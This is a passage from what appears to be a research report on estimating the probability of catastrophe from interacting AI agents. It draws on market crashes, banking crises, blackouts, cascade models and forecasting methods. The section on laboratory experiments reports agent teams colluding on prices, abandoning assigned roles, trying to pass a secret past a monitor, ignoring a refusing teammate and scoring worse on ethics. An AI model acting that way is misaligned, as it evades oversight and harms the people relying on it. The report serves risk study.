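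Kirilenko and colleagues explain how high-speed traders made the crash worse. These traders habitually take the last few contracts available at a given price before slower traders can. On a calm day, this speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds. When almost everyone is selling, it drives the price down further, and the firms that normally stand ready to buy lose money and buy less.

This crash is quite close to what people fear from AI agents. The programs had different owners, each followed a rule that made sense to its owner, and they reacted to each other faster than anyone could follow. But trading programs of that era could do little except place and cancel orders. They could not persuade anybody, write new software or look for another way to reach a goal. The exchanges could also halt all of them at once and undo some of the damage afterwards, which nobody can do for agents that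 meet on the open internet. Kirilenko and colleagues think that such crashes shake confidence for a while but probably have little effect on how well markets allocate resources.

Later failures don't fill the gap in severity between the 2010 flash crash and a catastrophe. In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed faulty software that sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Unlike most of the 2010 losses, which were only on paper, this loss was real. But it came mainly from one firm's broken program, so a forecaster would have to leave it out of a base rate for harmful *interaction*.

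Better records would help, but researchers can't always get them. Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to measure how much high-speed trading costs the firms that keep markets supplied with offers, but couldn't because the regulator that held the data closed academic access after their first results came out.

### Banks

Bank contagion is the analogue with the largest losses. A failing bank cannot repay what it owes to other banks. It also sells assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of similar assets at other banks, and its depositors' panic can spread to other banks' customers. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, lending between banks nearly stopped. The US Government Accountability Office later reported estimates that the crisis cost the American economy between a few trillion dollars and more than $10 trillion.

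These crises are also common enough to count. Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia, economists at the International Monetary Fund, listed 151 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2017, or about three a year. The right denominator for a base rate is much less clear. Spread over somewhat fewer than 200 countries, three crises a year is a little under 2% per country. If a forecaster treats the world's AI agents as one more national banking system, the base rate is therefore about 2% a year. If the agents are more like all the world's banks together, at least one crisis a year is close to certain. The banking record gives no evidence about which comparison is better.

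Like AI agents, banks have separate owners and private information, and they can share a weakness, as when many used similar models to judge the safety of mortgage debt. But banks that hold the same bad loans can all fail without one failure causing another, and a count of banking crises doesn't separate these cases from contagion. Banks also fail over days or months, which gives central banks time to lend to them. And much of the size of a banking crisis comes from borrowed money, which has no obvious counterpart in a network of AI agents.

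### Blackouts

Engineers have studied cascading failure in power grids in more detail than in most other systems. When a transmission line fails, its current moves to other lines. If that overloads one of them, protective equipment disconnects it, and the current moves again. In August 2003 such a cascade cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint government inquiry put the American cost at $4 billion to $10 billion, and Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) lists the blackouts in India in 2012 and Turkey in 2015 as cascades.

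In a cascading blackout, each protective device does its job by protecting its own line, but together the devices cut power to a region. This is a good analogy for agents that are safe alone and dangerous together. But power lines have no goals, don't learn and can't send each other messages, and engineers know the physics that determines where the current goes next.

The most useful thing about blackouts is that small ones are common and researchers have measured how quickly they become rarer with size. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, write the pattern as

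P(S > x) ≈ Cx^(−α)

Here S is the number of customers who lose power, C is a constant, and α determines how quickly blackouts become rarer as S grows. This kind of distribution, called a power law, has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but far less so than under a bell curve. If AI failures followed a power law, forecasters could estimate the probability of a catastrophe from past failures.

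### From $100 million to $100 billion

Suppose interacting agents have caused a loss of at least x0 = $100 million. Under a power law, the probability that the loss also reaches x = $100 billion is

P = (x/x0)^(−α) = 1,000^(−α)

At α = 0.7, this gives 0.8%, or 1 in 126. At α = 1.5, it gives 0.003%, or about 1 in 32,000. The second answer is 250 times smaller than the first, and both values of α are within the range that people have debated for blackouts:

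| α | Where such a value comes from | Chance that a $100 million loss reaches $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Models in which each failure triggers, on average, one more | 3.2% |
| 0.7 | Simple fits to all the data give values between 0 and 1 | 0.8% |
| 1.37 | The value for city sizes in simulations by Nesti and colleagues | 0.008% |
| 1.5 | Fits that concentrate on the largest blackouts give values above 1 | 0.003% |

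A forecaster who takes α from the literature also has to check what it describes. Some researchers report the exponent for the probability of *exceeding* a size, as in the formula above. Others report the exponent for the probability of the size itself, which is higher by 1. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* gives 3/2 for a model closely related to the one in the first row of the table, and subtracting 1 makes the two agree. Putting 1.5 into the formula by mistake would make the catastrophe look a thousand times less likely than the model implies. The same check is needed for *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023), which lists values from 1.3 to 2.0 for North American blackouts.

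The disagreement about α is partly about what causes large blackouts. Nesti and colleagues argue that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do. When a grid breaks into pieces, a blackout is large mainly if one of the pieces contains a very large city. In their simulations of the German grid under moderate load, nearly 98% of blackouts involved only one such break, and even under heavy load fewer than 4% involved four or more. If they are right, the blackout exponent mostly reflects the distribution of city sizes and would be no guide to AI agents, however similar the cascades look. The older branching models, in which many small failures trigger one another, would apply more naturally to AI agents, but they leave out the physics of the grid.

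Besides a value for α, the extrapolation needs the same power law to hold from $100 million to $100 billion. Real systems have limits (a blackout cannot affect more people than the grid serves) and may have thresholds beyond which damage suddenly gets worse. The extrapolation also assumes that dollar losses from AI agents behave like the number of customers affected by blackouts, and there is no evidence that they do.

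The result is also conditional on a $100 million failure, so the forecaster still needs to know how often such failures occur. A 5% chance of a $100 billion loss within five years would require about 1.3 of them a year at α = 0.7, but more than 300 a year at α = 1.5. A few years of good records could test the second possibility, since hundreds of failures on that scale would be hard to miss.

### Recorded AI incidents

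A forecaster looking for such records would probably start with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. It includes two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. It also includes the Flash Crash, so a forecaster who treats trading failures and AI incidents as separate reference classes will count that event twice.

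The entries concern real harm from automated systems, which makes them more relevant than power lines. But most don't involve interaction among AI agents, and the 737 MAX software was a fairly simple control program, not an agent in the modern sense. A count of entries also lacks a denominator. If reports double in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested. Reporters can also miss interaction among agents once they have found one faulty system. Investigators documented such interaction well in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but that is one case.

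### Groups of agents in the laboratory

Experimenters can repeat a situation as often as they like, which should make it possible to measure a failure rate directly. Huang and colleagues, who simulated 15 kinds of group failure, mostly ran each condition between three and ten times. Some of their results were:

| Failure | Conditions | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers keep prices high | Plain instructions | 1 of 5 |
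| | Advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| | The same advice and a patient personality | 3 of 5 |
| A medical team adopts a biased senior colleague's wrong plan | No comment on the colleague's standing | 0 of 10 |
| | A note that the colleague is highly experienced | 10 of 10 |
| A worker abandons its assigned role to earn more | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 10 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 of 10 |
| Two agents pass a secret number past a monitor | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 10 |

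In another test, a model working alone always asked what the user meant by an ambiguous travel or trading request, but the same model never asked when it was part of a team that divided up the job. For a request about "Springfield", the team picked one of the many towns with that name.

In the medical experiment, one added note raised the error rate from zero to 100%, although it came with a warning that authorities can be wrong. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the note well, but medical teams of AI agents have no single failure rate.

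Several of the other comparisons use too few runs to show much. By the formula used earlier for quiet years, zero collusion in 5 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, so the differences between the three groups of sellers could easily be due to chance. The explanations also need care. In a test with a false news story, a summarising agent wrongly called the story true in 6 of 10 runs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the majority, but their table shows that in 4 of those 6 runs, more agents had called the story fake than true.

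Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran larger comparisons between single agents and teams in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They used 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical ones, including ten consulting jobs modelled on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. Teams scored better on business and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed cases in which it had refused the job. Refusals did less good in a team because when one agent declined to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

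Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, followed this up with a task in which agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and repeated most conditions about 30 times. The programs that teams built caught fewer sepsis cases:

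| Model | Team's result compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower |

The test set contained 28 patients with sepsis, so a gap of 59 points means that the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of them on average. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so the results don't show that more capable models make worse teams in general. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that nobody can forecast how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, and that a team that does well on one task may not do well on the next.

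How people organise a team of agents matters as much as the model. Agents tended to notice problems outside their own part of the program and leave them alone. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help, but performance returned to the level of a single agent when the manager wrote a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) likewise reports that changing only the order in which agents speak can greatly change the outcome.

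### Why these rates don't transfer

None of these experiments measures the probability of failure in ordinary use, because the researchers picked situations in which failure was likely. In the sepsis task, the team had to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Treating 27 of the 100 patients at $4,000 and discharging the other 73 at $500 already costs $1,445 on average. This is a sensible way to find out which goal a team gives up, but it doesn't measure how often hospitals will face such a choice. Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic scenarios exist in which a team behaves worse than a single agent, and they call this claim "deliberately narrow."

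A rough formula shows what else a forecaster would need:

expected catastrophes per year = N × q × f × e

The expected number of catastrophes a year is N × q × f × e, where N is the number of agent groups in use, q is the share of them that meet the dangerous situation in a year, f is the share of those that fail, and e is the probability that a failure grows into a catastrophe. Suppose there are a million groups, 1% of them meet the situation each year, and all of those fail. If one failure in 10 million becomes a catastrophe, the expected rate is one catastrophe every thousand years. If one in 100,000 does, it is one every ten years. Experiments measure f, but even if they measured it perfectly, the expected rate could still differ a hundredfold depending on e.

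Some studies measure failure relative to a reference group rather than as an absolute rate. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) keeps the models fixed and changes only the rules they operate under. It compares how often they end up in an unsafe outcome with how often a cooperative reference group does under the same rule. A positive gap means the models settled on a bad outcome when a better one was available. The gap could be larger under a fairly safe rule than under a very dangerous one, so its size doesn't show how often the models fail.

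Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations with other evidence and testing agents in stages, each with slightly more exposure to real consequences. This would gradually replace guesses about q with observations, but it can't do the same for e, because nobody will run a test that could cause a catastrophe.

### Normal accidents and circuit breakers

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason to expect trouble. At the plant, a pump failed, a valve stuck open, and a light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. The designers had planned for minor faults like these, but not for the combination. Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems with both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts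 affect each other in ways that designers did not intend and operators can't see, and tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody has time to intervene.

Fast AI agents that work for different owners and depend on each other's output seem to have both properties. But Perrow called these accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, not because they happen often. His theory gives no frequency and doesn't imply that an accident will be large. It also doesn't rule out statistical estimates. Insurers can't foresee the exact sequence of faults in next year's chemical plant accidents, but they can set premiums because they have records of many plants over many years, whereas there are no comparable records for AI agents.

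One reply to Perrow is that people can loosen the coupling. The five-second pause in 2010 did that, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses. According to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the American securities industry, regulators later banned "stub quotes", the absurd placeholder prices at which some trades in the crash took place, and introduced a mechanism that prevents trades outside a set price band. No American crash since has matched the speed and depth of the one in 2010, but that is weak evidence for the safeguards, because such crashes were also rare before them.

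Perrow argued that safety devices are themselves parts of the system and add interactions of their own. On 24 August 2015, the stock market's new circuit breakers paused trading nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price investment funds while trading in the funds' underlying shares was halted. In a power grid, cascades spread when protective devices disconnect overloaded lines. Circuit breakers seem to work best when one operator can stop everything at once and stopping does little harm, as on a stock exchange. A network of AI agents that runs hospitals, deliveries and payments for thousands of owners might not meet either condition.

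### Whether missing base rates explain the gap

A takeover by misaligned AI has no precedent either, so missing precedents alone can't explain why forecasters publish fewer probabilities for multi-agent catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability of takeover through a chain of steps, without a base rate for the final event. Others reason by analogy, for instance from the way humans came to dominate other apes, but that is a single, remote case.

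Multi-agent catastrophe arguably has better analogues than misalignment does. In market crashes, banking crises and blackouts, many separate actors or components produced harm that none of them would have caused alone, and the losses were measured. Forecasters of misalignment have nothing comparable. On this evidence, base rates should have made multi-agent forecasts slightly more common than misalignment forecasts, not less.

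The analogues may discourage forecasters from publishing probabilities. They suggest anything from about three crises a year to no catastrophe in 16 years, and the estimate for a single large loss can change 250-fold depending on one disputed exponent. A forecaster who sees this may decide that any figure would be embarrassing, whereas a forecaster of misalignment has no data that could contradict a figure. This is speculation, and none of the forecasters discussed so far gives it as a reason. It would also be a poor reason, since an estimate doesn't become more reliable because there is less evidence to contradict it.

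The lack of agreed steps to catastrophe is a more plausible obstacle than the lack of precedents. Carlsmith could base his estimate on a scenario of powerful systems seeking power that others had already worked out in some detail. For interacting agents, a forecaster would first have to decide how many there are, what connects them, what they control and who can switch them off. The experiments suggest that such details can move a failure rate from zero to 100%. Misalignment forecasts also depend on uncertain details, but forecasters have debated for years which ones matter.

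## Who is asked: complex-systems researchers and AI risk forecasters

Physicists, ecologists and engineers have studied for decades how failures spread through connected systems, so they might be able to supply some of the missing steps to catastrophe. Many of them work in complexity science, the study of systems such as markets, food webs and power grids, whose parts interact in ways that make the whole hard to predict. Perhaps multi-agent catastrophe rarely gets a published probability because those who understand cascades and those who publish AI forecasts are different people with different habits.

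### Whom the organisers invited

The best-known AI surveys were not aimed at complexity researchers. AI Impacts invited people who had published at certain AI venues. Its 2023 list left out AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, so specialists in that subject qualified only if they had also published at a more general venue, as many do. AI Impacts would not have invited a physicist who published network models only in physics journals. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their survey to researchers in AI safety and governance. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, about a third of the experts specialised in AI, and most of the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks or on existential risk in general. The superforecasters qualified through their past forecasting accuracy, regardless of their knowledge of networks.

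Saeri and colleagues recruited more widely for their Delphi study, drawing contacts from conference attendees, publications and professional referrals. They preferred subject experts to forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. They accept that the resulting probabilities may be less well calibrated.

Many of the Delphi experts are among the study's 188 coauthors, who list their affiliations. Two work at the Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science at an Australian university, and one at MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society. Nobody lists a centre for complexity or network science, but about a fifth call themselves independent, and an affiliation may reveal little about a person's expertise. For example, David Manheim lists the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, which doesn't sound like a complexity institute,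 but in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* he examines how a certain kind of complexity could make society fragile enough for a catastrophe.

Manheim also suggests that such dangers get less attention because people find a complex interplay of failures, or a risk that nobody can clearly specify, harder to picture than a disaster with one specific source. He was writing about catastrophic risk in general, but his explanation applies more to multi-agent catastrophe than to a takeover by a single AI system.

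*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, by Arnscheidt and colleagues, provides the best evidence that the two groups work apart. They describe one strand of research on how risk emerges within the complex global system and another on worst-case outcomes such as human extinction, and write that connections between them "remain limited". Researchers in the first strand usually consider smaller catastrophes and have written little about advanced AI. Those in the second have often listed hazards one by one, without asking how society would amplify them.

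This is a judgement by people who read both literatures, not a count of citations, and it concerns global risk as a whole. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI risk forecasters and complexity researchers cite each other, so the gap between those two groups is an inference.

### Multiplying steps and looking for thresholds

Forecasters of misalignment usually break a scenario into steps and multiply the probabilities, as Carlsmith did. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, found the same technique in estimates of nuclear war and of pandemics started by laboratory accidents. The technique is attractive because a critic who disputes the probability of one step can substitute another and see how the answer changes.

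Writing out the steps of an estimate doesn't guarantee agreement. Beard and colleagues mention two analyses of dangerous influenza research that both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape and spread. The two results differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

Groups that use this method face another problem. Multiplying the median answers for each step can give a different result from taking the median of everyone's final answers. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that agents become widely connected, and then the chance that a catastrophe follows if they do. One says 10% and 90%, another 50% and 50%, and the last 90% and 10%. The median for each step is 50%, which gives a product of 25%. But the experts' own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

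Complexity researchers tend to build a model of a network, vary one of its properties and look for the point at which its behaviour changes. In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied pairs of networks that depend on each other, as when a power station needs the internet to operate and the internet needs electricity. In a standard random network whose nodes have four links each on average, a large connected core survives until random failures remove 75% of the nodes. When every node also depends on a partner in a second network of the same kind, randomly removing about 39% of the nodes from one network makes both fragment abruptly.

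This result gives a precise condition for collapse, not a probability. To turn it into a forecast, someone would have to estimate how often 39% of the nodes fail at once and judge whether real networks resemble the random ones in the model. Neither task is part of the mathematics, and a network researcher can write an excellent paper without attempting them.

### A small cascade model

A simpler model shows why forecasts of cascades are so sensitive to what goes into them. Suppose that one AI agent fails and that each failure triggers, on average, R further failures. The first failure leads to R others, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

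1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

If R is above 1, each round is larger on average than the one before. The cascade may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it keeps growing as long as there are agents left to affect.

| R | Average number of failures | Chance that a cascade never dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 58% |

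(The last column assumes an endless supply of agents and a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent events.)

R depends on both how reliable the agents are and how people connect them. If each agent sends its work to 4 others, and a failure has a 20% chance of spreading along each connection, R is 0.8. If companies connect each agent to 6 others instead, R rises to 1.2, even though no agent has become less reliable.

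A good safety record can therefore be misleading. While R is 0.9, investigators regularly see small cascades that average ten failures each and always stop. A 20% increase in connections raises R to 1.08, and each new failure then has about a 14% chance of starting a cascade that doesn't stop by itself. Investigators couldn't have estimated that chance by counting past runaway cascades, because there were none.

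Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment in which 100 ladders lean against a wall and somebody ties them together. Each ladder becomes much less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all do. Connections between agents could likewise prevent many small failures, for example by letting one agent take over another's work, while making a large failure more likely.

A forecaster will not know R exactly. Suppose she thinks every value from 0.8 to 1.1 is equally likely. Her best guess is 0.95, which gives cascades averaging 20 failures and no chance of a runaway. But a third of her range is above 1. If 100 agents fail independently in a year and each failure can start a cascade, the chance that at least one cascade runs away is about 32%. That is almost the same as the chance that R is above 1, so nearly all of the forecast comes from her uncertainty about R.

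She could also overestimate the risk by treating the 100 failures as independent. Averaged over her range, a single failure has about a 3% chance of starting a runaway cascade, and 100 independent chances of 3% would make at least one such cascade about 95% likely. That figure is too high because every failure shares the same R. If R is below 1, none of the 100 will start a runaway cascade in this model, and if R is well above 1, at least one almost certainly will.

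Carlsmith's estimate is less sensitive to a small error than the cascade model is. Raising one of his 65% steps to 70% increases the final answer by about 8%, say from 5% to 5.4%. In the cascade model, raising R from 0.95 to 1.05 increases the chance that each initial failure starts a runaway cascade from zero to about 9%.

The model leaves out a lot, including the fact that real networks run out of agents and that people can disconnect them. Most failures are also harmless. For example, a million agents could pass on a wrong date without causing any deaths. So the probability that R exceeds 1 is not the probability of a catastrophe.

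But a forecaster can make this threshold one step in a longer argument. She might give R a one-third chance of exceeding 1, the resulting runaway cascade a 10% chance of disabling essential services, and that failure a 5% chance of killing a million people before anybody could stop it. The product is about 0.17%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's, so the two ways of working are compatible.

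The steps in such an argument affect one another, since a faster cascade would be harder to stop. A Bayesian network can represent this as a diagram of linked variables, in which the modeller gives each variable a separate probability for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. The diagram can't contain loops, so the modeller has to represent feedback as a series of moments, with the agents' state at one moment affecting their state at the next. Beard and colleagues rated Bayesian networks highly for handling uncertainty but low for accessibility, because building one takes so much skill and knowledge of the system. When they wrote, nobody had used one to study existential risk directly.

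### The case against a single figure

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), two legal scholars and a mathematician, argue for acting without precise probabilities in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They argue that AI systems and their surroundings have the properties of complex systems, including feedback loops, cascades and rare but very large failures. They conclude that regulators face "deep uncertainty" and can't count on reliable forecasts of what AI will do or what harm it will cause.

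They advise regulators to act before anyone knows a risk's exact probability or size, because the harm from delay can multiply while the burden of precautions usually only adds up. If failures double every day, waiting ten days makes the problem about a thousand times larger, whereas ten days of precautions are roughly ten times as burdensome as one. Regulators should therefore pay attention to how connected AI systems are and how quickly a failure could spread, and be ready to tighten standards after worrying interim test results.

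This is a good argument against waiting for a forecast, but an early, rough probability could still help regulators act sooner. Kolt and colleagues don't discuss estimates of AI catastrophe.

Arnscheidt and colleagues raise a different difficulty. They argue that whether a hazard becomes a catastrophe also depends on how vulnerable society is and on what amplifies the damage. If agents that manage a power grid cause a blackout, the number of deaths depends on hospital generators, water pumps and how soon engineers can restart the grid. Arnscheidt and colleagues prefer to speak of one global catastrophic *risk* with many contributors rather than a list of separate risks. A researcher who takes this view may see little point in estimating a separate probability of catastrophe from interacting agents. The same researcher should also object to a separate probability for misalignment, though perhaps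 less strongly, since the harm from a misaligned system that tried to seize power might depend less on the state of infrastructure.

They also think the global system is too complex for anyone to know all its connections, which makes it impossible to list every possible outcome or agree on the probabilities. They still call for better forecasting under these conditions and suggest structured expert surveys as one method.

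Beard and colleagues are more critical of the numbers themselves. They reviewed more than 60 sources that quantified existential or related risks, and found that every estimate for AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They rated ten methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility and usefulness, and each scored badly on at least one criterion. Individual opinions were among the easiest to produce and the worst at handling uncertainty. They object to figures with no stated method or range. They want more estimates from structured methods such as Delphi studies, and they named AI as a subject that needed them, five years before Saeri and colleagues' experts answered.

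None of these three works supports a general refusal to give probabilities, and their arguments also apply to many causes of catastrophe besides interacting agents. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* treats the lack of precedents as a major difficulty, but that difficulty also applies to many other causes.

### Experts who would rather not say

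Better evidence of reluctance comes from another field. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished interviews in which Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts had little training in probability, and many disputed that this was possible. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not, and had the experts work out what properties such a disease would need. They then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well, and only one still called such a disease impossible. But they didn't want him to quote them, because they thought even discussing such an extreme event could damage their reputations.

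Complexity researchers may feel the same way about AI catastrophe. A physicist can defend a threshold in a network model to colleagues, but has no similar way to defend a 3% chance that AI agents kill a million people. No one has shown that this is why complexity researchers stay silent, or even that they do so more than other scientists. Manheim's interviews suggest that experts would be less reluctant if the interviewer took them through a scenario and didn't publish their names.

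Forecasters argue that refusing to give a probability leaves an implicit one in place. Suppose a regulator could prevent a possible $100 billion loss by spending $100 million to keep groups of agents apart. On average, this is worth doing if the loss would otherwise have more than a 0.1% chance of happening. A regulator who looks only at expected losses and decides not to spend the money is implicitly treating the probability as below 0.1%. Beard and colleagues likewise hold that choosing which dangers to work on, and trading one off against another, requires quantifying them.

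The reply is a reason to give a forecast, but the forecast doesn't have to be a single figure. If an expert puts the chance between 1% and 30%, the regulator should pay, because the whole range is above 0.1%. If the range is 0.01% to 1%, the regulator needs to know more about how the probability is distributed within it. Complexity researchers could therefore give useful forecasts as ranges, or as a probability that R is above 1, without claiming precision they don't have.

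### People who belong to both groups

The Delphi study is the strongest evidence against a sharp division. The 109 experts who rated multi-agent risks were not necessarily specialists, but the panel included people who had written about these dangers. Saeri and colleagues thank Noam Kolt for taking part, so even someone who argues for acting without precise probabilities was willing to join a study that collected them. The study's coauthors include The Anh Han and Chandler Smith, who helped write Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks. The published names don't show which risks each person rated.

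Hammond and colleagues' report makes it harder to attribute the lack of published probabilities only to the separation between the two fields. Its contributors know both the AI safety literature and the research on interacting agents, but they gave no probability for the dangers they described. Critch, who also works on both subjects, did publish a figure, so expertise in interaction doesn't prevent people from forecasting, even if it doesn't reliably lead them to do so.

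The separation between fields may still explain part of why forecasters publish fewer probabilities for multi-agent catastrophe than for misalignment. Researchers who worry about misaligned AI have spent years alongside people who publish probabilities, and some, like Carlsmith, publish their own. They could write down a chain of steps without bringing in methods from physics. A well-grounded forecast of a cascade among agents requires an estimate of something like R, and the people who know how to model it mostly work in other fields. This would explain a shortage of good multi-agent forecasts better than a shortage of rough ones, because plenty of rough misalignment forecasts have no better foundation than a rough multi-agent forecast would.

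Researchers could test the explanation by asking complexity scientists and AI safety researchers the same question about multi-agent catastrophe. They would ask a random half of each group for a single probability and let the other half give a range. If complexity scientists refused more often than AI safety researchers when asked for a single probability, but not when allowed a range, the form of the question would be the main obstacle. If both groups answered equally readily in either form, the lack of forecasts would be due more to hardly anyone having asked.

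## Writing a question that can be resolved and scored

A forecasting tournament needs a more exact question than a survey does. To reward accuracy, organisers have to name an event that outsiders can observe, a deadline, a source that decides whether the event happened, and a rule that turns each probability into a score. "Will AI agents cause a disaster by acting on each other?" has no deadline or deciding source, and two careful readers could disagree about whether a particular blackout counts.

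*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the Forecasting Research Institute turned experts' worries into usable questions. The team drafted several versions of each question and compared how much of the original worry each version kept, how easily it could be resolved and how hard it was to read. They also looked for events that the written rules would include or exclude contrary to what the expert meant.

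One expert, for example, worried that a company's AI decisions could do as much damage as a major oil spill and that the company would ignore the feedback. For the question to resolve yes, a large company had to cause $10 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths, and a panel of experts had to conclude that this would not have happened without the company's AI. Similar damage then had to happen again within five years, because repeated damage is easier to observe than whether a company ignored feedback.

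### The Brier score and rare events

The most common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − o)². Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

They can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so honesty is the best strategy.

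For rare events, however, dishonesty or carelessness barely worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes 50% and reports 5% adds 0.2025 to their expected score. One who believes 1% and reports 0.1%, also a tenfold understatement, adds 0.000081, which is 2,500 times less.

The score is also likely to favour the less accurate forecaster. If the true probability is 1%, the event fails to happen 99 times out of 100, and each time a forecaster who said 0.1% scores slightly better than one who said 1%. Organisers would need about 300 such independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event. A logarithmic score penalises the low forecast more heavily when the event happens, but that forecast still scores better the other 99 times. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from the forecasting platform GJ Open, describes leaderboards that rank users by how far they beat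 the crowd. On a question where everybody answers about 1%, hardly anyone would move up or down.

Near-term questions about AI separate forecasters much better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the result that language models later achieved on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, while experts gave it 21.4%. Treated as forecasts of a single yes-or-no event, these would score 0.82 and 0.62. That difference is about 2,000 times as large as the difference between forecasts of 1% and 0.1% when nothing happened.

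But success on near-term questions may not identify the best long-term forecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 had differed more than fivefold, and their similar near-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's forecast.

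Extinction causes a further problem, because nobody would be left to collect a prize. If organisers can score a forecast only when humanity survives, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and publishes p has an expected penalty of (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = 0 whatever q is. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay about the 2022 contest, explains that the organisers offered most of the prize money for other things, such as persuasive arguments and forecasts of smaller disasters that might lead to extinction. The problem matters less for multi-agent catastrophe as the Delphi study measured it, because nearly all forecasters would survive an event that kills a million people.

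### Scoring forecasters against each other

For dates after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to research the question carefully does best by researching it too.

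Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast outcomes such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases about a month ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third only by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes on a second measure that included participants' stated uncertainty. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but the test covered only about a month, and the panel had a record on similar questions.

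The weakness is that forecasters can agree on a wrong answer. If three forecasters win only when their answers match, they can all win by writing zero. Karger and colleagues reply that this won't happen if at least one forecaster is known to work hard and hard work leads everyone to the same answer. The second assumption looks doubtful for AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months in the tournament without either side materially changing the other's views.

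The tournament asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of other people's forecasts, which were used to calculate reciprocal scores. According to Hadshar, superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often discussed forecasts with each other. People with high scores also tended to give lower risk estimates. The five best-scoring AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. If organisers gave more weight to those five, the published estimate would fall, but there is too little evidence to know whether it would become more accurate.

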